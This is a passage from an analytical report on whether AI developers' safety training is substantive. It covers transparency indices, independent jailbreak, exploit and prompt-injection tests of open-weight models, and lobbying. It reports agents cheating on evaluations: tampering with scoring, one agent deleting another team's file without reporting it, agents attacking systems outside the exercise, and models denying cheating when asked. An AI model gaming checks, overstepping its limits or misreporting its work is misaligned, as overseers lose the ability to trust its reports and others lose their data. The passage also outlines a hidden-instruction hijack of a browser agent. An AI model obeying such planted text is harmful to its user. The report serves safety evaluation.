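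Paskov and colleagues wrote their standard for open-weight models, and most developers still fell short, which partly answers Mistral's complaint. But the paper applies its own standard to models that developers had already released, so the result doesn't show that 36 families broke an accepted rule. It also doesn't show that developers never tested them, since a developer might run all the usual tests for a closed model and still satisfy none of the four.

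OpenAI has shown that a developer can test for tampering before it gives a model away, and publish conclusions specific enough for readers to dispute. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker would, to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in any of these areas. OpenAI also concluded that the release would add little to the biological capabilities people could already get from open models, because those models came close on most of the tests.

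A test like this is expensive, and few companies have OpenAI's staff or equipment. Smaller developers could still run simpler tests and publish the results. Mistral argues for leaving the choice of controls to businesses, and businesses need test results to make that choice. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral offered a system for screening users' prompts but no further testing of its models' capabilities.

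### How much do developers disclose in general?

Safety tests may be missing from a company's documents because it discloses little about anything. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose overall, using 100 indicators that range from training data to a model's effects after release. The average score was 41. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI tied for last with Midjourney, an image-generation company, at 14. The index did not score Moonshot.

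Open-weight developers scored higher as a group than closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta finished in the bottom half. When a company publishes a model's parameters, people can run the model, but they learn little about how the company chose the data or tested the model.

Meta's score fell by 29 points from the previous year and Mistral's by 37, partly because the researchers had made several indicators stricter. That can't be the only cause, because IBM and the business software company Writer raised their scores significantly on the same indicators. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, which suggests that a company able and willing to disclose can satisfy most of the indicators.

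Companies were especially secretive about their training data, including where it came from and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. This makes a gap of purpose hard to detect, because a company that won't describe its data is unlikely to reveal how many of its RLHF comparisons concerned harm.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines many more models and a different set of risks. It scores 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 183 later sources, most of them from outsiders, on how well they cover seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside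 researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more rigorously.

These subjects are far from biological weapons, and the study left reports by specialist evaluators of such dangers out of its statistics. Its interviews with developers are still useful here. Reuel and colleagues asked about information that only a developer can supply with authority, such as where data came from and what training cost, and learned that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. For the same reasons, a company could leave safety results it already has out of a model card.

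### Companies that rely on another company's tests

Some companies sell AI agents built on another developer's model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. They give the model tools and instructions so that it can browse the web, fill in forms or buy tickets. When customers ask about safety, these companies can point to the model developer's safety work.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, a project led by Leon Staufer at the university. The index covers 30 prominent agents and draws on public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from the three leading developers, had their own system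 cards.

Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model while disclosing little or nothing about the agent. OpenAI or Anthropic may indeed have tested the model thoroughly, and the agent's developer may have chosen it for that reason. But those tests covered the model, not the agent, whose behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory, how it plans and what it is allowed to do without asking.

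Suppose a model reliably refuses to help users steal someone's data, and a company connects it to a browser and the user's email account. The user asks the agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to forward the user's messages to a stranger. A test of harmful requests would not reveal this problem, because the user's request is harmless. In 2025, security researchers found that attackers could use malicious text on a web page to take over a browser agent in much this way. Developers had documented such vulnerabilities for only two of the 30 agents.

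Browser agents, which operate with the least supervision, also had the largest gaps in their safety information. The researchers could not fill in 64% of the safety-related entries for them, compared with 43% for chat agents. The researchers excluded developers valued at less than a billion dollars, so most of these gaps are hard to excuse by a lack of money.

Staufer calls the contrast between detailed claims about ability and thin evidence about safety "a weaker form of safety washing". That seems fair for a company that answers questions about its agent by citing tests of the underlying model, but it is less fair for one that makes no safety claim at all, and the totals do not separate the two. The index also counts agents built on their makers' own models. It covered five Chinese agents, which mostly do not use the American models, and the developer of only one had published any safety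 framework or compliance standard.

### Does unpublished mean untested?

All of these counts measure what companies have disclosed. To get from there to what companies have done, we need to know how likely a developer is to publish a test that it has run. Let $p$ be the chance, before we look, that a developer ran a particular test, and let $d$ be the chance that it would publish the result if it had. If we look and find nothing, the chance that it ran the test anyway is

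$$P(\text{tested} \mid \text{nothing published}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose that $p$ is one half. If developers publish nine out of ten of the tests they run, a developer's silence reduces the chance that it ran this test to about 9%. If they publish only one in five, the chance is still 44%, so we have learned very little.

Nobody knows $d$ for safety tests. A company that has run a test can easily report a good result, which cautious customers would like to read, but it is more tempted to leave out a bad one. A developer that reports no results is therefore more likely than one that does to have skipped the test or gotten a bad result. However, Z.ai appears to have evaluated GLM-5 without publishing the details, and the developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had ordinary commercial reasons for withholding information.

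The inference is also stronger for some companies than for others. xAI already had a model card with results on biology and hacking, so it could easily have added a result on AI research. That omission is stronger evidence than the same omission by a company that publishes no safety results, because we know xAI was willing to report tests, including some with unflattering results.

The Future of Life Institute says that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also says that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. This second limitation affects the grades of better-documented companies. Meta's D+ in risk assessment, for example, is based partly on the company's own account of its tests, which may be accurate but which the institute does not check.

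Companies could have filled some of the gaps by answering the institute's questionnaire, which asked about outside testing, internal use of models and safety teams. Meta, Z.ai and the three leaders answered it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This looks bad, especially for xAI, which had taken part before.

But failing to answer a questionnaire is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic, which came first in the institute's index, did not prepare a report for Stanford CRFM in 2025, so the researchers collected the information themselves. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports to CRFM fell from 74% to 30% in a year. A company may be tired of questionnaires, distrust the people who send them, or see no benefit in replying. The institute also counts survey participation as an indicator, so a company that ignores the survey loses credit for that alone, and its low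 grade is not independent of its failure to reply.

Chinese companies have another reason to publish less. They answer to binding rules, whereas American companies often describe their safety practices in voluntary policies. The Chinese rules require companies to register algorithms, assess the security of a service before launch, label AI-generated content, record where training data came from and make models refuse certain requests. The national standard for carrying out the security assessment is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance with the binding rules. Authorities can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can suspend a service.

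A Chinese developer may therefore have tested its model extensively for its regulator and seen little reason to describe the tests in a technical report. Even if DeepSeek publishes no figures on how often V4 refuses forbidden requests, it may have measured this. The threat of penalties may even make such testing more dependable than an American company's voluntary promise. But an assessment that only the regulator has seen is of little use to someone abroad who downloads the model.

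These rules do not explain the missing tests for dangerous abilities. Özcan and colleagues describe China's main regulation on generative AI as mostly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The institute found no binding national rule or national standard that explicitly addresses risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Government guidance recommends attention to these risks, and a draft standard from Shanghai lists several of them, but neither requires DeepSeek or Alibaba to run tests.

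## What do independent tests find in models described as safety-trained?

Outsiders can test a finished model even when its developer keeps its safety results private. Open weights make this easy because testers don't need the developer's permission. In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2, a successor to Z.ai's GLM-5. Z.ai had mentioned safety evaluations of GLM-5 but had not described them.

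Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI finished assessing it on July 8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Z.ai had said a good deal about the model's coding ability but had reported no results for hacking, safeguards, or resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent.

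### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, such as planning an attack or getting past common defences. It gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much security work is innocent or criminal depending on who wants it done. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals) and used whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

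GLM-5.2 behaved quite differently as an agent, and never refused during the ten tasks CAISI ran. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a public set built on real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, the model received a flawed version of V8 and had to build the most powerful exploit it could, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages per task and recorded when a model or its safeguards stopped the work.

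Ten tasks is a small sample, and all ten concerned the same piece of software. If GLM-5.2 refused 26% of such tasks on average, CAISI would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing no refusals in ten. However, the model could have stopped at hundreds of points within each task and never did.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave confident but useless instructions would also have scored badly.

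GLM-5.2's best results came in tests of whether instructions hidden in the material an agent reads could hijack it. CAISI set up a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly available attacks, none of which hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

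### Harmful work that looks like ordinary work

The most likely explanation for this pattern is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse requests that sound harmful, but gave it much less training on harmful tasks with no stated motive. Building an exploit looks like a hard programming problem, and Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to solve those. If its training data contained few cases where the right response was to stop halfway through such a task, the model would have learned to finish. Developer B's hypothetical model went wrong in the same way, by learning to help with ordinary requests and then helping with harmful ones too.

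Z.ai probably did at least some refusal training, because a model without any would be unlikely to refuse most openly malicious requests and keep refusing them under a well-known jailbreak. This is an inference from the model's behaviour, since Z.ai hasn't published the data that would confirm it.

The hijacking results are weaker evidence about Z.ai's concern for the public, because developers have a commercial reason to train models to resist hijacking. A company that runs an agent on its own email wants the agent to ignore a stranger's instructions. Refusing to write an exploit has no such appeal, and it annoys customers who work in security. The training therefore seems to protect users better than it protects other people, as we would expect if customers can judge the first kind of protection and hardly ever see the second.

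Z.ai could also have decided to allow exploit development. People who defend software need to know whether an attacker could use a flaw, and a model that refuses to check can't help them. Leading developers face the same dilemma, but can partly address it by choosing their customers. Anthropic, for example, first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders. Z.ai can't choose who uses a model it has given away, so the same decision carries more risk. Outsiders don't know whether Z.ai weighed that risk, because it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

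SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2 and got what looks like a worse result. The model refused most of the malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications).

The tasks probably explain the difference. SaferAI was comparing the models' abilities, and found GLM-5.2 a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator measuring ability has good reason not to state a criminal purpose, since a refusal spoils the measurement. SaferAI's hacking tasks were therefore closer to CAISI's ten exploit tasks than to its 30 openly malicious requests, and on exploit tasks the two evaluators agree. In biology, CAISI chose sensitive questions,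 while SaferAI's dual-use tasks may have looked more like ordinary research.

How evaluators accessed the model matters less for GLM-5.2 than for its competitors. CAISI ran the downloaded weights without any added filters. If SaferAI did the same, no filter could have blocked its tasks, and if it used Z.ai's online service, any filters there let every task through. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, but Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights, so those refusals may have come from its training or from filters added to it.

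The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short hacking tasks and a series of simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but AISI easily got past the refusals. Like SaferAI, AISI was measuring ability and did not try openly malicious requests, so its results support CAISI's finding only for requests with no stated motive.

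### Training or filters?

Some of the difference between GLM-5.2 and the American models may come from filters rather than training. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the public gets them, with any filters the companies had placed around them. It ran GLM-5.2 without a filter, as someone who had downloaded the model would. CAISI did not test Z.ai's online service and warns that results there might differ.

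Suppose that training makes a model refuse a share $t$ of harmful requests, and that a filter blocks a share $f$ of those the model would have answered. The whole system then blocks

$$b = 1-(1-t)(1-f)$$

In a hypothetical example, a closed model's training makes it refuse half of all harmful requests, and a filter catches 90% of the rest. Together they block 95%. An open-weight model with no filter refuses 60%, so it looks far worse even though its training did more. An outsider who can measure only the total share blocked, $b$, cannot work out the share refused because of training, $t$.

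Comparing whole systems is the right way to find out what a criminal can get hold of, since he can run GLM-5.2 without a filter but can't do that with Claude. However, it is a poor way to find out whether Z.ai's training was nominal, because the American systems' filters make their training look more effective than it is.

CAISI's capability tests give some indication of how much the filters contribute, because CAISI ran them with the American models' filters off and their trained refusals in place. On the full set of 41 ExploitBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38% of the available marks, GPT-5.5 earned 41% and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. The American models could hardly have scored so well if they had refused most of the tasks. Their training, like Z.ai's, apparently allows a good deal of exploit development, and their makers rely on filters to stop it. SaferAI's results for Claude may be largely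 due to those filters, although SaferAI tested a slightly older Claude on different tasks.

An evaluator with enough access can test a model's safety training separately from the filters added to it. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release in November 2026. OpenAI supplied several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. In one test, SecureBio measured how often the model refused to help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With all of OpenAI's safeguards in place, it refused every time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version with the biology filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them.

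SecureBio told OpenAI on October 30, and within about a week received an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. The public could not have noticed the problem or the repair, because the full system blocked every request throughout. Still, for a while, a leading developer's model had almost no trained refusals in this one area. The low refusal rate somewhat overstates the danger, since in some cases the model replaced the hazardous DNA sequence with a harmless one before it helped.

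Developers can also change an online service at any time, which makes test results harder to rely on. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models from ten developers respond to the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. Most models hardly changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of benign prompts that one of Anthropic's models answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. A result for an online service is therefore valid only for the day of the test, whereas anyone can repeat a test on downloaded weights years later. The low October figure also shows that heavy refusal can keep biologists from getting answers to harmless questions, so we shouldn't assume that the model that refuses most often has had the most careful training.

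### How did Z.ai's next model compare with its description?

Z.ai said much more about safety when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and thought it so capable that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, giving selected security partners access first. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said its layers of protection included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

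Delaying a release is better evidence of whether a developer takes safety seriously than a sentence in a model card, because the developer gives something up by waiting. But a two-week delay is a small sacrifice, and saying that a model is too good at hacking to release yet is also effective advertising.

At the end of September, Anthropic researchers published their own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). They report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with Z.ai and has warned publicly about open weights. Its comparison also has the same weakness as CAISI's, because it sets Claude's whole system against an open-weight model.

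Even so, the range of 64% to 100% is high enough to matter. It is also consistent with everything Z.ai had said. Someone who downloads the model can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the training remains. Z.ai may well have trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, but not well enough to withstand simple attacks. If Z.ai's tests during the two-week delay resembled Anthropic's, they should have revealed this weakness before the weights were released. Z.ai may not have run such tests, may have run them only on its online service, or may have seen the results and released the weights anyway.

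The security research company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best performance Irregular had seen from an openly available model, and that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. The model's ability to carry out attacks makes its weak safeguards more worrying.

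### Easy questions and hostile ones

Broader comparisons suggest that other developers' models also show GLM-5.2's gap between obvious and disguised harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists leading models' scores, as of late 2025, on standard tests run by Stanford researchers. On SimpleSafetyTests, a short list of plainly dangerous requests, every model scored at least 0.92 out of 1. On HarmBench, a harder collection, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, but DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 and xAI's Grok-4 0.40.

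A company that wanted to look safe could have quoted its model's average score, which was a respectable 0.84 for Grok-4. A company's standing also did not reliably predict how its model would do on the harder test, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65, almost the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) measured how often five language models answered safely. It first used five published sets of questions covering dangerous requests, social bias and values, then repeated the test with established jailbreak attacks.

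| Model and developer | Safe answers, standard tests | Safe answers, under attack | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI | 91.6% | 54.3% | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google | 88.1% | 41.2% | 46.9 |
| Doubao 1.8, ByteDance | 82.1% | 31.4% | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, Alibaba | 80.2% | 33.4% | 46.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, xAI | 66.6% | 46.4% | 20.2 |

Every model did much worse under attack, so if a large drop were a sign of nominal adoption, it would count against OpenAI and Google as well as everyone else. Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or nearly last in every respect, but by their own figures it came second under attack, ahead of Gemini. Its performance fell less than the others' partly because it started lower.

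The study supports the reading of GLM-5.2 in one respect. Qwen3-VL ranked second for compliance with published rules such as the EU's AI Act, but fourth under attack. Ma and colleagues conclude that it follows explicit rules closely but struggles when someone disguises what they want. They also argue that GPT-5.2 has absorbed the meaning of its safety rules and doesn't depend on brittle filters. Their tests can't establish that, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's weights and the researchers saw only the whole system's output.

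Several choices in the study make small differences hard to interpret. An AI classifier from Alibaba's Qwen family judged most of the answers. The researchers also used a Qwen model to discard questions that were too easy, which may have left questions that Alibaba's models find unusually hard. Scores on the social bias questions ranged from 45% to 99%, so a model's standard average can be low for reasons unrelated to dangerous requests. In the tests that combined text with images, models did not always do worse under attack, and GPT-5.2's share of safe answers rose from 92.1% to 97.2%.

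In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared four models under identical conditions. All four were closed, so the test did not compare a filtered service with bare weights. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each model's safeguards reliably and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. These are still results for whole systems, but all four companies could add any filters they liked. Google's safeguards broke for under $300, as xAI's did, even though Google runs the separate assurance evaluations described earlier and xAI's published safety testing is far less extensive.

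### Do agents cheat?

A model can refuse every dangerous request and still behave badly on ordinary tasks. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat by exploiting flaws in how their work is checked. Researchers also call this reward hacking.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeated the runs five times. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent was told to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

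Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest, but the rates for two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were higher.

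These results fit the leaders' reputations at the top of the table but contradict them at the bottom. Google's models are spread across most of the range, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash performed worst of the models the report names, even though Google tests its models carefully. A high cheating rate does not prove that a developer's safety training was a sham. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, which can teach an agent that passing the check is what counts. Training on more comparisons that favour refusing dangerous requests would not necessarily correct that.

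Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse show smaller differences between the latest models. Its attacks obtained help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra in 2.9% of single attempts, and from Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2%. But attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 26% of the time against Astra and about 47% of the time against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure and developers can ban them, so these figures only illustrate how quickly repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

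The leaders' own models cheated more often on other tests a few months earlier. In July 2026, AISI reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that it had given hacking exercises with fixed rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Chinese technology reporter 茄子 (2026) writes in *最新安全评估报告* that the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model. Some agents looked up the answers online, and others attacked systems outside the exercise.

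We can't compare these rates with Gray Swan's to see whether the newer models have improved, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. AISI thinks that how much a model cheats depends largely on its developer's training techniques, including alignment training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models would not admit what they had done when AISI asked them. AISI's staff therefore review the run records by hand before they publish a model's scores.

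## Have safety techniques been cited to resist regulation or reassure users?

Critics suggest that developers talk about their safety training to keep regulators away and to reassure customers. Independent tests can show that a developer's safety training is weak, but not why the developer talks about it. A letter in which a company asks a government to drop or soften a rule, giving its safety training as the reason, would be good evidence of the first motive. For the second, good evidence would be a buyer who relied on a statement about safety training when choosing a model. At least one public institution has done something close to that, but letters asking governments for such changes on these grounds are surprisingly hard to find.

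### How a safety technique could weaken a law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue in detail that AI companies use protective technology against regulation. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described two ways for a company to reduce the burden of the law. It can avoid existing law by arranging its conduct so that the law doesn't apply or is hard to enforce, as file-sharing networks such as KaZaA tried to do with copyright. It can also change the law, which Wu thought of mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge add that technology can help change the law too.

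Their examples of avoidance mostly concern data. In 2018, Google and Mastercard used encryption to find out which online advertisements had led to purchases in shops. Neither had to show the other its raw records, which protected customers to some extent. But companies can argue that encrypted data is no longer personal data, so privacy law doesn't cover it.

A company can try to change future law by presenting its own safety measures as a substitute for binding rules. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire can't spread across it. They think open releases, evaluations and alignment techniques can all be used this way.

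Google provided two examples in 2021, when the EU was drafting its AI Act. It asked lawmakers to exclude open-source software from the Act, saying such software was important to innovation. The final version exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they fall into certain categories such as high-risk uses. Google also urged lawmakers to favour privacy-enhancing technologies, including federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices without gathering their data in one place. It then said that developers using these methods would struggle to show that their datasets met the Act's requirements. Google may well have been right, but it was also giving lawmakers a reason to relax the requirements.

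Companies describe evaluations as rigorous in their own safety frameworks but tell governments that the science is immature. Anthropic's framework says that its tests provide "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI's calls its own "science-backed". Yet OpenAI described the science to governments as "nascent" in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point in 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He called the immaturity of the science a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Lawmakers who accept both claims will let companies test themselves while the science matures, and the companies will have a large say in deciding when it is mature.

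However, both claims could be true, because a test can be good enough to guide a developer's decisions but too crude to determine who has broken the law. Democrats on the House Science Committee, who had no AI model to sell, made much the same point in a letter criticising SB 1047. They called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill would depend on significantly underdeveloped. Amodei also saw benefits in pushing companies to develop the science, so his letter was more than a request to avoid regulation.

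Yew and Judge have less evidence about alignment techniques, which matter most here. Developers often present constitutional training as AI supervising AI. Yew and Judge argue that this description hides the people who prepare and check the data, and makes it harder to say who is responsible when a model causes harm. They have a point about the hidden work, since Anthropic's original experiment still relied on human raters to judge helpfulness. But they describe no case in which a company escaped liability because a machine had done the checking. Their main evidence that such descriptions affect governments is a set of documents from the European Parliament.

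A technique can help a company resist regulation and still protect people. A factory's private fire brigade, for instance, can put out fires and also give the owner an argument against inspections. Even if a company cited RLHF in its lobbying, that wouldn't prove that it had adopted RLHF in name only.

### The European Parliament's chatbot

According to Yew and Judge, the Parliament's archivists wrote that constitutional training "ensures" that an AI follows constitutional rules. They wrote this in documents about a chatbot that uses Claude to answer questions about the Parliament's historical archives. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained the documents through a request and quotes them in *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025).

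The archivists wrote that the chatbot's model followed a constitutional approach, which "ensures that answers provided respects the values" in the United Nations' Declaration of Human Rights. They also wrote that the training set had been evaluated for "compliance" with this approach, and they cited Claude's training as a protection for personal data. These claims overstate what the technique can do, since a model can fail to learn the principles it is trained on.

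But archivists acquiring a chatbot wrote these words, not legislators deciding how to regulate one. Yew and Judge obscure this distinction when they attribute the language of "compliance" to the Parliament as a whole and treat it as a sign that such framing is already displacing human oversight. Nothing in the passages ICCL quotes suggests that the Parliament relaxed a law because of constitutional training.

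The documents are better evidence that such claims reassure buyers. *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*, a customer story on Anthropic's website, lists "Constitutional AI" among the chatbot's key features, alongside support for several languages, and describes it as "Ensuring trustworthy and controlled use of AI technology". The seller and the buyer both used the word "ensure" for a training method that can't ensure trustworthy or controlled use. According to ICCL, the Parliament had carried out neither a risk assessment nor a data protection impact assessment. If so, the archivists seem to have accepted a description of Claude's training in place of checks they should have made themselves.

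Other considerations influenced the choice. The Parliament already used Amazon's cloud services, which offered Claude, and its staff compared Claude with Amazon's own Titan model on thirty questions in French. Neither did well. When asked about a former president, Claude gave the name "Robert Schuman 7", which is probably a Brussels address. The constitution may have helped the archivists justify a choice they had made largely for convenience.

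The seller was a leading developer that had published its principles and its research on the method. A fast follower that offered only the phrase "constitutional training" might have had more trouble convincing the same buyer.

### What companies told lawmakers

California's SB 1047 drew many letters before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Local News Matters (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google all wrote to lawmakers at length, and that the industry's main complaint was that the bill would harm open source and startups. Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta, warned that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make everyone more dependent on proprietary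 ones.

Some supporters of open models also argued that openness makes AI safer. Mozilla, writing with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, called open source one of the clearest ways to reduce risk and bias. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source would help people deploy AI "more evenly and safely" and keep power out of the hands of a few companies, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Safety in this sense comes from wide access to a model, regardless of how the developer trained it.

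Meta's letter also criticised the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", which resembles the argument that evaluations are too immature. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, instead argued in a joint letter urging a veto that the bill should have regulated misuse rather than how developers build models. An opponent with this view has little reason to bring up safety training, because it thinks the law shouldn't regulate training.

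Meta came closer to citing its safety work in a 2024 federal consultation on open-weight models. Meta (2024) told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, that its licence prohibited various harmful uses and that it had withheld some tools it considered too risky. It also pointed to Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, and supported outside red-teaming, in which people try to make models misbehave. But an attacker can ignore the licence and run the model without Llama Guard.

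NTIA doesn't appear to have found such safeguards especially reassuring. It wrote that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was limited, and that the protections available to closed models might prove significantly better.

Meta made a different argument in Europe. In July 2025, it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act. PPC Land reported that Meta cited legal uncertainties, while OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to sign. Anthropic praised the code's transparency and wrote that it showed how "flexible safety standards" could preserve innovation. Yew and Judge would expect a company to prefer flexible standards, but Anthropic said this while accepting the code.

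California's SB 53 is evidence against the idea that voluntary safety work keeps regulation away. Senator Scott Wiener, who had earlier written SB 1047, introduced the bill in 2025, and it became law. His office noted that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety protocols, and said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Project Liberty reports that Wiener asked Google, Meta and OpenAI for their views, and that most executives in the industry stayed neutral.

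The companies could hardly call these duties impossible after committing to them. Yew and Judge might reply that the companies had, in effect, helped draft the law that would bind them. That is probably partly true, but the commitments still made legislation easier, and a company that made them to prevent any law would have wanted the opposite.

### The campaign for open weights

A bigger dispute followed in July 2026, when Trump administration officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and Nvidia, responded with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers by early August. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI and Google signed late, after people noticed their names were missing, according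 to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

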